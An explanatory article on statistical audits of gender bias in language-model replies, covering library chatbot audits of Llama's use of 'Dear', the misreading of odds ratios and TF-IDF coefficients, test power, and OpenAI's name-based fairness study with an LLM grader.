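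| Gemma-2 9B | 2025, university | 0.32 | 0.28 | 1.72 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 2026, university | −1.12 | −0.12 | 0.92 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 2026, public | −0.28 | −0.92 | 0.44 |
| GPT-4o | 2025, university | −0.04 | 0.08 | 0.72 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2025, university | −0.36 | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2025, university | 0.92 | 0.15 | 1.85 |

Classifiers predicted the patron's sex better than chance only from Llama's replies, and only when Llama answered for a university library. In 2025, logistic regression was correct in 1,375 of 2,500 predictions (55.0%), compared with the 1,250 expected by chance. In 2026, both logistic regression and XGBoost did better than chance.

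These accuracies show that Llama's replies differed but don't identify the words responsible, so Wang and colleagues fitted another logistic regression to all of Llama's replies. They looked for words whose p-value was significant after a correction for the number of words, and whose coefficient was at least 0.69 in either direction, which means that one extra unit of TF-IDF weight at least doubles or halves the odds that the patron was a man. Only "Dear" met both conditions, and only in the replies to university patrons.

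### How large these margins are

The emails in the 2025 audit stated the patron's role, so predicting role can be compared with predicting sex. With six roles, random guessing is right 16.7% of the time. The classifiers beat that by 5 to 7 percentage points for Ministral, 10 to 11 for Llama and 33 to 38 for Claude. All of these results were significant except one of Ministral's. Greetings and other polite phrases accounted for much of the difference. GPT-4o, for instance, used "Dear" more often for graduate students and faculty than for undergraduates, and less often for staff and people from outside the university.

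For Llama, however, the raw margins understate how predictable sex was relative to role, because a perfect classifier would have a margin of 50 points for sex but 83.3 points for role. Llama's best margin for role, 11.05 points, was 13% of the maximum. Its margins for sex were 10% of the maximum in 2025 (5.00 points) and up to 12% in 2026 (5.76 points). By this measure, the sex suggested by a patron's name was nearly as easy to guess from Llama's replies as the role stated in the email. Claude's margins, by contrast, were 45% of the maximum for role and about 1% for sex.

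Classifiers can also detect gender in texts about people. *Identifying and Mitigating Gender Cues in Academic Recommendation Letters* (2026) used letters for applicants to a medical residency programme. The researchers replaced all names and gendered pronouns with female ones, but language models trained on the letters still predicted the applicant's gender with 63% accuracy, and with 60% after the most telling words were removed. The male and female applicants may have had different careers, so the differences between their letters may not all come from how the writers treated women and men. The clues were spread over many adjectives, verbs and nouns, whereas in Llama's replies only one word stood out.

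### Two analyses of the same replies

The 2026 results for university libraries almost certainly come from the same replies as the 2025 results. For all three downloadable models, the number of replies is the same and the average length matches to the word (222 words for Llama, 215 for Ministral and 165 for Gemma-2). The margins of error match too, and the rates at which Llama used "Dear" agree to within a tenth of a percentage point. Newly generated replies would have varied more. The two audits therefore provide only one piece of evidence about Llama's greeting.

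If the replies are the same, the change in Llama's margins must come from the analysis. Logistic regression's margin fell from 5.00 to 3.64 points, while XGBoost's rose from 2.32 to 5.76 and became significant. A faint racial difference in Llama's replies disappeared. Logistic regression had detected it in 2025 with 18.6% accuracy, against 16.7% for chance.

The most likely cause is the length of the word list, which was 120 words in 2025 and 50 in the newer analysis, according to the October 2026 revision. An earlier description of the newer analysis also gives 120, so this explanation is not certain. With fewer irrelevant words, XGBoost has fewer accidental patterns to learn, while logistic regression may have lost some words that each helped a little. Whatever the cause, an auditor shouldn't conclude much from any single classifier, because which one reaches significance can depend on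 a choice as minor as the length of a word list.

The reuse also complicates the comparison with public libraries. If the replies are the same, the university emails in the 2026 audit included the line stating the patron's role, although that study's example email doesn't show it. The public library emails were new and, judging by their example, had no such line. Llama used "Dear" most for undergraduates, so the missing line, and not only the different questions, could explain why the public library replies showed no gap.

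Finding a significant result in one setting but not in another also doesn't prove that the settings differ. Chance could explain the difference between logistic regression's margins of 3.64 and 1.12 points, but not the larger difference between XGBoost's margins of 5.76 and 0.32. Counting "Dear" in the public library replies would be a more direct check.

### Differences the classifiers could miss

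The other five models had no significant margins for sex, but the test could detect only fairly large differences, so these models may still have treated women and men differently.

If a classifier is guessing, its accuracy on one run of 500 replies will typically differ from 50% by √(0.5 × 0.5 / 500), or about 2.24 percentage points. The average over five runs has an expected standard error of 2.24/√5, or 1.0 point.

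A t-test on only five numbers needs a large t to reach significance, because five numbers give a poor estimate of how much the runs vary. To meet the corrected thresholds, t has to exceed about 5.4 in the 2026 audit and 6.6 in the 2025 audit. With a standard error of 1.0, the average margin has to exceed about 5.4 and 6.6 points, respectively.

Two of Llama's three significant margins, 5.00 points in 2025 and 3.64 points in 2026, were below these values. They were significant because the five runs agreed unusually closely. In 2025, the standard error for logistic regression was only about half a point, and chance alone produces such close agreement about 9% of the time. If the runs had varied as expected, only XGBoost's margin of 5.76 points would have been significant.

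How different do the replies have to be to produce a margin of 5.4 points? Suppose that "Dear" is the only difference, and that a classifier guesses "woman" whenever it sees the word and "man" otherwise. With Llama's rates, it would be right this often:

½ × 0.66 + ½ × (1 − 0.48) = 0.59

Guessing a patron's sex only from whether the reply uses "Dear" would beat chance by 9 percentage points, half of the 18-point gap in the word's use. No classifier in either audit beat chance by more than 5.76 points. The other words on the list apparently reduced the classifiers' accuracy more than they improved it.

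A gap in a single word can therefore produce a margin over chance of at most half its size. A margin of 5.4 points would require a gap of at least 11 points, and a margin of 6.6 points would require at least 13. In practice the gap would have to be wider, because the classifiers achieved only 40% to 65% of the margin that the one-word rule could. If GPT-4o had opened with "Dear" in 60% of its replies to women and 50% of its replies to men, the 2025 audit would probably have missed the difference. The researchers looked at individual words only if a classifier had beaten chance, so they would not have found the gap that way either.

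A test that treated all 2,500 guesses as one sample, instead of averaging them into five scores, would have been more sensitive. Even with the same corrections, it would have lowered the required margin to about 3 points. Llama's three significant results would still have passed, but no other margin for sex would have.

### Counting greetings directly

An auditor who already suspects the greeting doesn't need a classifier. She can count how many replies to women and how many to men open with "Dear" and compare the two rates. The number of replies needed depends on the size of the gap and on the power of the test, which is the probability that it detects a gap that really exists. For a power of 80% and the usual threshold of 0.05, the number of replies needed for each sex is roughly

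n ≈ 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, and 7.84 comes from the chosen power and threshold. For rates of 66% and 48%, the formula gives about 115. A slightly more exact version gives 118, so 120 replies to women and 120 to men would usually be enough to reveal Llama's gap. The audits had about ten times as many, and with 1,250 replies for each sex the gap is about nine times its standard error. This puts it well beyond chance, however the classifiers performed.

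By the same formula, distinguishing 60% from 50% takes nearly 400 replies for each sex, and distinguishing 55% from 50% takes about 1,600. The career-advice audit by Amiri-Margavi and colleagues used 30 prompts for each identity. With one reply to each prompt, it would usually have detected only gaps of about 35 percentage points or more if it had compared a yes-or-no feature, such as "opens with Dear", between two identities.

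Counting also has a weakness, because the auditor must choose the word in advance. If she notices a word that seems more common in replies to women and tests it on those same replies, she will sometimes mistake a chance difference for a real one. She can avoid this by testing the word on new replies, or by testing every word on the list and correcting for the number of tests. With 1,250 replies for each sex and a correction for 120 words, she would still usually detect a gap of about 9 points. Classifiers remain useful when the difference is spread thinly over many words.

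### What the audits did not measure

Neither the classifiers nor a count of greetings can show whether an answer is correct or helpful. If Llama had given Sarah the wrong population for 1963 and David the right one, the replies could have had the same TF-IDF weights, because particular figures are too rare to be on the word list. A chatbot could also recommend a suitable book to one patron and a useless one to the other in almost the same words. Wang and colleagues name factual accuracy as a subject for future research. Researchers would have to check the answers against reliable sources or have librarians grade them without seeing the patrons' names.

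Masking "Ms." and "Mr." prevented the classifiers from using these titles to predict a patron's sex, but it also removed a form of gender-linked language from the data. If a chatbot wrote "Dear Ms. Chen" to women and "Dear David" to men, the audits could not have detected the difference. An auditor could have avoided this by replacing every title with the same placeholder, such as "TITLE", and keeping the placeholder on the word list. The audits could then have detected whether women and men got titles at different rates.

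Every email was in standard written English, and a test that varies only names would miss a reaction to dialect. Wang and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Valentin Hofmann and colleagues, which found that language models expressed positive views of African Americans when the text mentioned race, but expressed strongly negative stereotypes about people who wrote in African American English.

**Combinations of sex and race.** The audits tested sex and race separately. If Llama used "Dear" 18 points more often for Black women than for Black men, but equally often for women and men in the other five groups, the average gap between women and men would be only 3 points, and neither audit would have found it. Wang and colleagues say they had too few replies to test combinations. That is true for subtle differences, but each of the twelve combinations had about 208 replies per model, enough for a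 direct count to detect a gap of around 14 points between women and men within one racial group. The existing data could therefore show whether Llama's use of "Dear" differed by sex in all racial groups or mainly in a few.

### Newer models

All six models in the audits date from 2024 or the first half of 2025, and companies have since replaced them with much more capable ones. Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the library audit on a 2026 model. Several 2026 studies tested related questions, but on older models.

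The closest of these, *Who Gets Which Message?* (2026), had models write messages aimed at particular groups, such as older women or working-age men. It found that Llama-3.3, a later version of Llama, wrote more formally for women than for men. That would fit a habit of greeting women with "Dear", if that greeting counts as formal. But the prompts in that study specified the audience, so adapting the text was part of the task, while the librarian chatbot received only a question with a name under it. The results also varied between models.

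Companies test newer models for differences between users. OpenAI lists a first-person fairness evaluation in its safety documentation for GPT-5.6, a model from 2026. To learn how a current chatbot greets its patrons, a library would need about 240 emails if the gap is as large as Llama's, or about 800 if it is closer to 10 points.

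## What the odds for the word "Dear" mean

*Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models in Academic Library Reference Services* (Wang, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) reports that Llama-3.1 8B used "Dear" in 66.2% of its replies to female names and 48.4% of its replies to male names. It also reports that when "Dear" was present, the study's statistical model was "roughly 2,700 times more likely" to classify the reply as addressed to a woman. Both descriptions come from the same 2,500 replies, but the second misreads a coefficient, as some arithmetic with odds shows.

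### From probability to log-odds

The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, p/(1 − p). A probability of 50% gives odds of 1, 75% gives odds of 3, and 25% gives odds of 1/3. Odds have no upper limit, and they grow much faster than the probability as it approaches 100%. An increase in probability from 99% to 99.9% raises the odds from 99 to 999.

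Logistic regression works with the natural logarithm of the odds, called the log-odds. Even odds have a log-odds of 0, odds of 3 have 1.10, and odds of 1/3 have −1.10. A weighted sum of word counts can come out at any positive or negative number. Log-odds can too, whereas a probability has to stay between 0 and 1. The model therefore sets the two equal:

log(p/(1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

In the library audits, p is the probability that the patron was a man, each x is the TF-IDF weight of one word in the reply, and each b is a coefficient that the software fits to the data. Wang and colleagues coded female patrons as 0 and male patrons as 1, so a word with a positive coefficient raises the probability that the patron was a man, and one with a negative coefficient lowers it. Reversing the coding would have flipped the signs of the coefficients without changing their sizes.

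If x₁ rises by one unit and everything else stays the same, the log-odds change by b₁. Adding to a logarithm multiplies the original number, so the odds change by a factor of e^b₁ (e is about 2.718). That factor is the odds ratio for a one-unit increase in x₁, whatever the unit is.

### The raw table

The rates need no regression. For 1,000 replies to each sex, they give the following counts.

| | Female names | Male names |
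|---|---|---|
| Replies with "Dear" | 662 | 484 |
| Replies without "Dear" | 338 | 516 |
| Odds of "Dear" | 1.96 | 0.94 |

A woman's odds of getting "Dear" were 662/338, or 1.96, and a man's were 484/516, or 0.94, which gives an odds ratio of about 2.1. The rates were 66.2% for women and 48.4% for men. Their ratio is smaller, at 1.37, and they differ by 17.8 percentage points.

With about 1,250 actual replies to each sex, the 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of values that fit the data) is 1.8 to 2.5 for the odds ratio and 14 to 22 percentage points for the difference.

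The odds ratio is the same, 2.1, when calculated in the other direction, from greeting to sex. Among replies with "Dear", the odds that the patron was a woman were 662/484, or 1.37. Among replies without it, they were 338/516, or 0.66.

A logistic regression with a single feature, x = 1 if the reply contains "Dear" and 0 if it doesn't, would reproduce the table exactly:

log(odds of a man) = 0.42 − 0.74x

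A coefficient of −0.74 gives an odds ratio of 0.48 (e^−0.74), so "Dear" roughly halves the odds that the patron was a man, or equivalently doubles the odds that the patron was a woman. The coefficient published in 2025 was −7.91, more than ten times as large.

### Odds ratios are not ratios of rates

An odds ratio of 2.1 here means that women were 1.37 times as likely as men to get "Dear", not twice as likely. Men got it 48.4% of the time, and 2.1 times that would be more than 100%.

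Medical statisticians have warned for decades against reading an odds ratio as a ratio of probabilities. In an example from *Potential Misinterpretation of Treatment Effects Due to Use of Odds Ratios*, 85% of patients on a drug survive for 30 days, against 70% on a placebo. The odds ratio is 2.4, but the drug makes survival only 1.2 times as likely. *Relative Measures of Association for Binary Outcomes* discusses a trial that subsidised rapid malaria tests, where the odds ratio was 2.7 but people with the subsidy were only 1.45 times as likely to get tested. It is correct to say they had 2.7 times the odds of getting tested, but many readers will take that to mean "2.7 times as likely".

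Researchers also make the mistake of reading odds ratios as ratios of rates. *What's the Risk* (George, Stead and Ganti, 2020) cites a review that found this error in 26% of 151 studies in obstetrics and gynaecology. A later review of obesity research found it in 23.2% of studies.

The odds ratio and the ratio of rates nearly agree when both rates are below about 10%. If a chatbot used "Dear" in 2% of replies to women and 1% of replies to men, both ratios would be about 2. If the rates were 98% and 96%, the odds ratio would still be about 2, but the ratio of rates would be only 1.02. Llama used "Dear" often, so the difference between the two ratios matters.

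Reading an odds ratio as a ratio of frequencies makes little difference for a word as rare as "driven" in an example from *Who Gets Which Message?*. The word makes up 25 of 500 adjectives in messages to men and 10 of 600 in messages to women. The paper gives an odds ratio of 2.47 and describes this as "approximately 2.5× more frequently". The 2.47 is an arithmetic slip. The paper's own formula gives 2.93, close to the 3.0 ratio of the rates (5% and 1.7%).

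Odds ratios remain popular for good reasons. They describe the relationship between two yes-or-no variables and come with a confidence interval, as Bland and Altman (2000) point out in *The odds ratio*. They are also convenient for taking other variables into account, because logistic regression produces them.

### What a "Dear" reveals about the patron

Suppose someone sees one of Llama's replies from the audit with the name removed. The audit had equal numbers of women and men, so the probability that the reply went to a woman is 50% before they look at the greeting. If the reply contains "Dear", the probability rises to 662/(662 + 484), or 58%.

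The probability that a reply containing "Dear" went to a woman depends on the share of the library's users who are women. If 30% are women, 1,000 replies include 300 to women, of which about 199 contain "Dear", and 700 to men, of which about 339 do. A reply with "Dear" then went to a woman in 199 of 538 cases, or 37%. It is more likely to have gone to a man, even though Llama uses the word in a larger share of its replies to women. If 70% of users are women, the probability is 76%.

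The odds ratio is 2.1 in all three libraries because it depends only on how Llama writes to each sex. This makes it useful for comparing audits with different mixes of users. It also means nobody can convert it into the probability that the user is a woman without knowing the share of women among the users.

### Where 2,700 comes from

In 2025, Wang and colleagues used logistic regression to find telling words, and the coefficient for "Dear" was −7.91. They calculated e^−7.91, which is about 0.00037, and inverted it to get roughly 2,700. The arithmetic is correct, but the sentence they based on it contains two errors.

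The first mistake is to treat odds as probability. An event with a probability of 50% can't become 2,700 times more likely, because doubling its probability already gives 100%.

Changing "more likely" to "higher odds" wouldn't fully correct the sentence, because the coefficient doesn't describe the presence of the word. Among replies without "Dear", the odds that the patron was a woman were 0.66. If the word's presence multiplied those odds by 2,700, they would be nearly 1,800 to 1, and more than 99.9% of replies with "Dear" would have gone to women. That is impossible in this audit, because about 57% of replies contained "Dear" and only half of all replies went to women. At least one in eight replies with "Dear" therefore had to go to a man, and 42% actually did.

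The coefficient corresponds to an increase of one full unit in TF-IDF weight. With the usual scaling, the squares of all the weights in a reply add up to 1, so "Dear" can have a weight of 1 only if no other word on the list has any weight in that reply. A reply containing little more than "Dear" would not answer a question about a city's population.

To get an idea of more realistic weights, suppose a reply to that question contains "Dear" once and "population" four times, and that "population" occurs in a third of all replies. By the basic TF-IDF formula, "Dear" gets 0.56 before scaling and "population" gets 4 × ln(3), or 4.4. Scaling divides both by √(0.56² + 4.4²), which is also about 4.4, so "Dear" ends up with a weight of about 0.13. Each additional word from the list would lower that weight.

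In 2026, Wang and colleagues described the unit correctly, reporting a coefficient of −5.96 and an odds ratio of about 0.0026 "per unit of TF-IDF weight". They also dropped the claim about 2,700. The next table shows the factor by which "Dear" raises the odds of a female patron under each of the two coefficients, for several possible weights.

| Weight of "Dear" in the reply | Factor with −5.96 (2026) | Factor with −7.91 (2025) |
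|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| 0.09 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| 0.12 | 2.0 | 2.6 |
| 0.20 | 3.3 | 4.9 |
| 1.00 | 388 | 2,724 |

At a weight of 0.12, the 2026 coefficient gives about the same factor of two as the raw table. This is only an illustration, since neither paper reports a typical weight for "Dear" and 0.12 is the value that makes the two results agree.

The odds ratio per unit fell from about 2,700 to about 390 between the two papers, although both almost certainly analyzed the same replies. This also shows how little we can learn about the replies from the per-unit figure. The shorter word list is a likely reason for the drop. When fewer words share the total weight of a reply, "Dear" gets more of it, so a smaller coefficient can describe the same difference.

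### Adjusted and raw odds ratios

Even with the right weight, the coefficient for "Dear" may not match the raw table, because it is adjusted for the other words on the list. It compares replies that have different weights for "Dear" but the same weights for every other word.

Adjusting for question type can change an odds ratio even when women and men ask the same questions. Suppose half of the women and half of the men ask about sports, and the chatbot uses "Dear" for 90% of these women and 80% of these men. The rest ask about population, and it uses "Dear" for 36% of these women and 20% of these men. The odds ratio is 2.25 for sports (9/4) and 2.25 for population (0.5625/0.25). Overall, however, 63% of women and 50% of men get "Dear", which gives an odds ratio of only 1.70. Both values are correct, but 2.25 applies to patrons who asked the same kind of question, and 1.70 applies to all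 patrons together. By contrast, the overall difference in percentage points, 13, is the average of the differences for the two questions, 10 and 16.

Adjusting for other words in the same reply can also remove part of the pattern the regression is supposed to measure. This happens if Llama tends to write "Dear" and "Best regards" together and the regression holds "regards" constant. Unlike the type of question, which is fixed before Llama writes anything, "regards" is part of the reply. A library that wants to know how often women and men get "Dear" has no reason to hold the sign-off constant.

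Adjusted odds ratios are as easy to misread as raw ones. *A simple method for estimating relative risk using logistic regression* found that the more common the outcome was, the more they exaggerated the ratio of rates.

### The coefficients for patrons' roles

The 2025 audit also fitted regressions for the patron's role, with undergraduates as the comparison group. GPT-4o's coefficient for "Dear" was +53.6 for graduate students. Under the paper's interpretation of −7.91, this would mean that "Dear" multiplies the odds that a patron is a graduate student rather than an undergraduate by about 2 × 10²³. With a word that informative, a classifier could almost always distinguish the two groups. Yet the classifiers identified the role from GPT-4o's replies only about 29% of the time, compared with 16.7% for guessing.

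The weight again explains much of this, but perhaps not all. With a weight of 0.12, a coefficient of 53.6 still multiplies the odds by about 620. The weight would have to be near 0.03 for the odds to be multiplied by only 5. GPT-4o's "Dear" may have had very small weights.

Another possible cause is near-perfect separation. If a word occurs in replies to one group and never in replies to another, increasing the coefficient always improves the fit, so there is no best value and the software stops at some huge number. If the word almost never occurs in one group, the problem can be milder, with a handful of replies determining the coefficient. A penalty on large coefficients can prevent this, but the regressions that produced these numbers had none.

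Complete separation probably doesn't explain the +53.6 coefficient. GPT-4o also had significant negative coefficients for staff (−28.7) and outside users (−35.9), so it must have used "Dear" with at least some undergraduates. Near-separation remains possible, and a count of "Dear" by role would show whether it occurred. The same problem can't affect the result for women and men, since Llama used "Dear" hundreds of times with each sex and left it out hundreds of times.

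Llama's coefficients in the 2025 audit should share a unit because they come from the same replies, so they can be compared. For "Dear", the coefficient for sex was −7.91, while those for role ranged from −11.1 for graduate students to −21.5 for outside users. A weight of 0.093 turns −7.91 into the raw factor of 2.1. Using the same weight for the role coefficients gives factors from about 2.8 to 7.4. By this rough measure, Llama's use of "Dear" depended more on the stated role than on the sex suggested by the name.

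Comparing different models is riskier, because the coefficients are on a different scale for each model's replies. Wang and colleagues averaged the coefficients across models, got +6.0 for "Dear" with graduate students, and concluded that language models reserve the word for this group. The average is positive only because of GPT-4o. The other three models with a published coefficient had −11.1, +2.1 and −15.2, which average about −8. In the replies from Llama and Gemini, "Dear" was associated with undergraduates.

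### Significance and size

According to the 2025 paper, any word that passed the audits' cut-off of log(2), or 0.69, must at least double or halve the odds when it is present. That would be true if each feature were a simple yes or no. At a weight of 0.12, however, a coefficient of 0.69 multiplies the odds by e^0.083, an increase of about 9%. The coefficient would have to be at least 5.8 in either direction to double or halve the odds at that weight, and "Dear", at −5.96, would only just qualify.

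The cut-off therefore filtered out very little, and most of the filtering came from the requirement that a word be statistically significant. Significance depends on the number of replies as well as the size of the difference. With 100,000 replies to each sex, rates of 57.5% and 57.0% would differ significantly at the usual 0.05 level, although the odds ratio is only 1.02 and no patron could notice the difference.

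The faulty cut-off did not matter for "Dear", because the raw table shows a difference of about the intended size. Wang and colleagues equate an odds ratio of 2 with a Cohen's d of about 0.4, on a standard scale where 0.2 counts as small and 0.5 as medium. The raw odds ratio of 2.1 for "Dear" also converts to about 0.4.

### Guessing from the greeting alone

Guessing "woman" whenever the reply contains "Dear" and "man" otherwise is right only about 59% of the time, though that still beats every classifier in the audits. If "Dear" made a female patron 2,700 times more likely, the rule would be almost perfect. The rule has an unfair advantage because it is tested on the same replies that revealed the word, but with a difference this clear, the advantage should be small.

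Neither paper explains why the classifiers did worse than a one-word rule, so the reasons are conjecture. One possible reason is noise from the other words. The 2025 classifiers learned from 2,000 replies at a time and used 120 words. By a rough calculation for logistic regression without a penalty, chance errors in that many coefficients typically shift a reply's log-odds by √(4 × 120/2,000), or about 0.5. "Dear" shifts them by only 0.3 to 0.4 from even odds, so the noise would often outweigh it. But noise can't be the whole explanation, because the same calculation gives 0.3 for the 50 words of the 2026 analysis. Logistic regression should therefore have improved, but it did worse.

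A penalty on large coefficients may also have contributed. The logistic regression classifier in 2025 had a penalty equal to half the sum of the squared coefficients, but the regression that produced −7.91 had none. A coefficient of −7.91 would alone add a penalty of 31, while knowing whether a reply contains "Dear" improves the fit to 2,000 replies by only about 32 on the same scale. The software would therefore have produced a much smaller coefficient, perhaps half the size. Words with larger weights can have the same influence with smaller coefficients, so the penalty affects them less.

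Finally, logistic regression treats a "Dear" with a weight of 0.2 as twice as informative as one with a weight of 0.1, though the greeting is the same and only the rest of the reply differs. XGBoost can test whether the weight is above zero, which is close to testing whether the word is there. That may be why XGBoost had the highest margin in 2026, although it still did worse than the simple rule.

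### How to word the finding

The two rates are the best way to report the result, because they can't be mistaken for another measure and a reader can calculate every other measure from them. An accurate sentence would be: "In simulated emails to university libraries, Llama-3.1 8B used 'Dear' in 66% of replies to patrons with female names and 48% of replies to patrons with male names, a difference of 18 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 14 to 22)."

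Anyone who wants a ratio can add that "Dear" was 1.37 times as common in replies to female names, or that its odds were 2.1 times as high. The second version needs the word "odds" and should always appear with the rates, because even researchers often misread odds ratios. A technical appendix can report the coefficient of −5.96 if it also gives the unit and mentions the adjustment for 49 other words.

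## Tone and stereotypes in real ChatGPT requests

The researchers in the library audits wrote their own questions, whereas Eloundou and colleagues used requests that people had sent to ChatGPT. They took about 1.1 million private prompts, added others from public collections such as WildChat, and had six OpenAI models, ranging from GPT-3.5-turbo to GPT-4o, write new replies. They gave the model each prompt with a name that mostly women have and with a name that mostly men have, as if ChatGPT had stored the name from an earlier chat.

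In this design it doesn't matter who first typed the prompt. A man's request for a cover letter could go to the model once as Ashley's and once as Anthony's. The study measures how a name changes ChatGPT's replies across the requests of all its users, not how ChatGPT handles the requests that women in particular tend to make.

The researchers also sorted prompts into 66 common tasks, such as writing a story, because an average over all prompts can hide a problem that occurs in only one kind of request.

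### What the researchers measured

People cannot read millions of replies, and reading private chats would raise a privacy problem. The researchers therefore used another language model, GPT-4o, to compare the replies and report only general results.

The grader judged whether one group got better replies than the other and looked for pairs of replies that matched a harmful stereotype. It also listed other differences between the replies, including tone, which the researchers call "axes of difference".

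The grader found no significant gap in quality between replies to female-sounding and male-sounding names. With so many prompts, a large overall gap would probably have shown up, but the grader could judge quality only from the information it was given. For example, a user might ask for "simple projects for ECE", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. If the model picks the wrong meaning, it may suggest five excellent projects that are of no use to this user. The grader could still give the reply full marks, because it isn't told the user's field either.

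### The net stereotype rate

As explained earlier, a chatbot that ignores names and picks education or engineering at random will still seem to stereotype its users in 25% of pairs. Eloundou and colleagues therefore subtract the pairs that go the other way:

net rate = forward rate − reverse rate

The forward rate is the share of pairs that match a harmful stereotype. The reverse rate is the share that would match one if the two names changed places. For the ECE request, let f be the probability that the woman gets education and m the probability that the man does. Then

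net rate = f(1 − m) − (1 − f)m = f − m

With only two possible replies, the net rate is the difference between the two probabilities. The next table gives the net rate for several imaginary chatbots.

| Woman gets education | Man gets education | Forward rate | Reverse rate | Net rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 25% | 25% | 0 |
| 90% | 90% | 9% | 9% | 0 |
| 55% | 45% | 30.25% | 20.25% | 10 points |
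| 45% | 55% | 20.25% | 30.25% | −10 points |

The chatbot that picks education 90% of the time produces far fewer apparent stereotypes than the one that picks it half the time, but only because its choices are more consistent. The name doesn't affect either chatbot's choices, and the net rate is zero for both.

The negative rate in the last row means that the chatbot leans against the stereotype. Negative and positive rates can cancel out in an average. If a model leaned toward the stereotype by 10 points on one prompt and against it by 10 points on another, its average net rate would be zero, even though the name affected both replies. A low net rate over many prompts is therefore good evidence that a model doesn't favour stereotypes overall, but weaker evidence that it ignores names.

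### How the grader finds differences in tone

An auditor can decide in advance what counts as a harmful stereotype, but tone is harder to assess because she may not know which differences to look for. Eloundou and colleagues used the language model in four steps to suggest possible differences and check them.

1. The model reads pairs of replies to the same prompt, one for each sex, and writes down how they differ. One pair might suggest "uses simpler words" and another "is more encouraging".
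2. The model merges entries that mean nearly the same, such as "uses simpler words" and "has an easier vocabulary".
3. For each feature left on the list, the model goes through many pairs and marks which reply has more of it.
4. The researchers calculate how often the reply to the female-sounding name had more of the feature. They keep the features for which this share differs from 50% by more than chance would produce.

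The model may have picked up ideas about how people talk to women, and these could influence which features it lists. But if it suggests "is more apologetic" and the replies to women aren't more apologetic, the share will be near 50% and the feature will drop out. This safeguard works only if the model can't tell which reply went to whom when it marks them. There is no similar safeguard against omissions, because a difference the model never suggests is never counted.

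The library classifiers had roughly the opposite strengths. They could check every word on a list without anyone having to suspect it first, but could not have described a reply as encouraging.

### How large the differences in tone were

Users with female-sounding names got simpler explanations and a warmer tone slightly more often than users with male-sounding names. The shares were close to 50%, the value that would mean no difference.

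If, for example, the reply to the woman is simpler in 52% of pairs and the reply to the man is simpler in the other 48%, no user could notice the difference by comparing replies with a friend. A researcher would need about 4,900 pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting it, according to the formula used earlier for counting greetings, adapted to pairs.

The library's use of "Dear" can be put on the same scale. If someone compared a library reply to a woman with one to a man and picked the one that opened with "Dear", tossing a coin when both or neither did, they would pick the woman's reply 59% of the time. That is 9 points above an even split, compared with 2 points for a share of 52%.

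The share measures how often one reply is simpler than the other, but not by how much. A result of 52% could come from a very slight simplification in every reply to a woman, or from pairs where the name made no difference 96% of the time and the woman's reply was always simpler in the other 4%. Most users would have little reason to mind the first case. The second would be more worrying, especially if those few replies left out details that the man received, because they would then differ in substance as well as style.

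Errors by the grader can also make a difference look smaller than it is. If s is the true share and the grader marks the correct reply with probability a, the measured share is

50% + (2a − 1) × (s − 50%)

Eloundou and colleagues found that their grader's ratings matched people's less closely for features of tone than for stereotypes. The true differences in tone could therefore be larger than the measured percentages. For example, a grader that is right only 60% of the time would measure a true share of 60% as 52%.

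### Which requests produced stereotypes

Across randomly chosen prompts, the net rate of harmful gender stereotypes was below 0.1%. On average, for every 1,000 pairs of replies, the pairs that matched a stereotype outnumbered the pairs that reversed one by less than one.

Measuring something so rare takes a lot of data. If 0.6% of pairs match a stereotype and 0.5% reverse one, a study would need about 86,000 pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting the 0.1-point difference. The library audit's 2,500 replies per model would have been far too few for this.

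The net rate was much higher for some tasks, exceeding 2% when GPT-3.5-turbo wrote stories. According to OpenAI's summary of the study, *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT*, the newer models stayed below 1% on every task, and open-ended requests with long replies were the most likely to produce stereotypes.

Stereotypes have many more opportunities to appear in a story than in an answer about the boiling point of water, because the model has to choose details such as who the hero is and what the characters do for a living. If each story involved 20 independent choices, and each choice had a 0.1% chance of introducing a stereotype, about 2% of stories would contain at least one.

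The rate for stories can be high even when the average is low. If stories made up 1% of all prompts and had a net rate of 2%, and all other prompts had a rate of 0.05%, the average would be about 0.07%. But the 2% rate is the relevant one for someone who uses a chatbot mainly to write bedtime stories.

Stories also show how much the results depend on the definition of harm. Eloundou and colleagues found that the main character's gender tended to match the gender suggested by the user's name. A girl called Ashley might be glad to get a heroine. But if Ashley's heroines were usually nurses and Anthony's heroes usually surgeons, most people would see a stereotype. The grader has to decide whether each pair of replies shows a harmful stereotype, so a stricter or looser grader would report a different rate.

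Even a very low rate can affect many people on a large service. If a chatbot answered 10 million prompts a day while able to see the user's name, a net rate of 0.05% would mean that about 5,000 replies a day would have been less stereotyped if the name had suggested the other sex.

### Before and after reinforcement learning

Eloundou and colleagues also tested versions of the models from before reinforcement learning and found gender biases 3 to 12 times as large as in the finished models. A finished model with a net rate of 0.1% would have started between 0.3% and 1.2%.

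This is the study's most useful result for chatbot builders because it compares two versions of the same model. It is also good evidence against the simple theory that biased raters make models more stereotyped, at least for OpenAI's models and the stereotypes the grader recognised.

The comparison doesn't show what caused the improvement. People who rated the answers may have marked stereotyped ones down. Reinforcement learning may also have reduced the bias merely by making the models more consistent. For example, if the earlier version interpreted "ECE" as education for 60% of women and 40% of men, the net rate would be 20 points. If training then made education the usual interpretation, the figures might become 96% and 94%. The net rate would fall to 2 points, but the model would not have learned to treat women and men alike, and it would now misinterpret almost every engineer's request.

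The distinction matters for greetings because greater consistency would tend to shrink any gap, including one in the use of "Dear", while ratings that penalize stereotypes would not affect a greeting that nobody considers a stereotype. Slightly higher marks for courtesy toward women would widen the gap. The same training could therefore make a model less stereotyped while making its manners depend more on gender.

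### How far to trust the results

All of these figures depend on GPT-4o's judgement, so the researchers had people rate some of the same replies, using public prompts. OpenAI reports more than 90% agreement between GPT-4o and the human raters on gender stereotypes. This is reassuring only if the sample includes many stereotyped pairs. If people found stereotypes in 5% of pairs, a grader that never found any would still agree with them 95% of the time.

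The grader, GPT-4o, was also one of the six models tested, all of which OpenAI built. If they all learned to treat some stereotype as normal, the grader might not flag it. Human raters reduce this risk, but they can check only a small part of the material.

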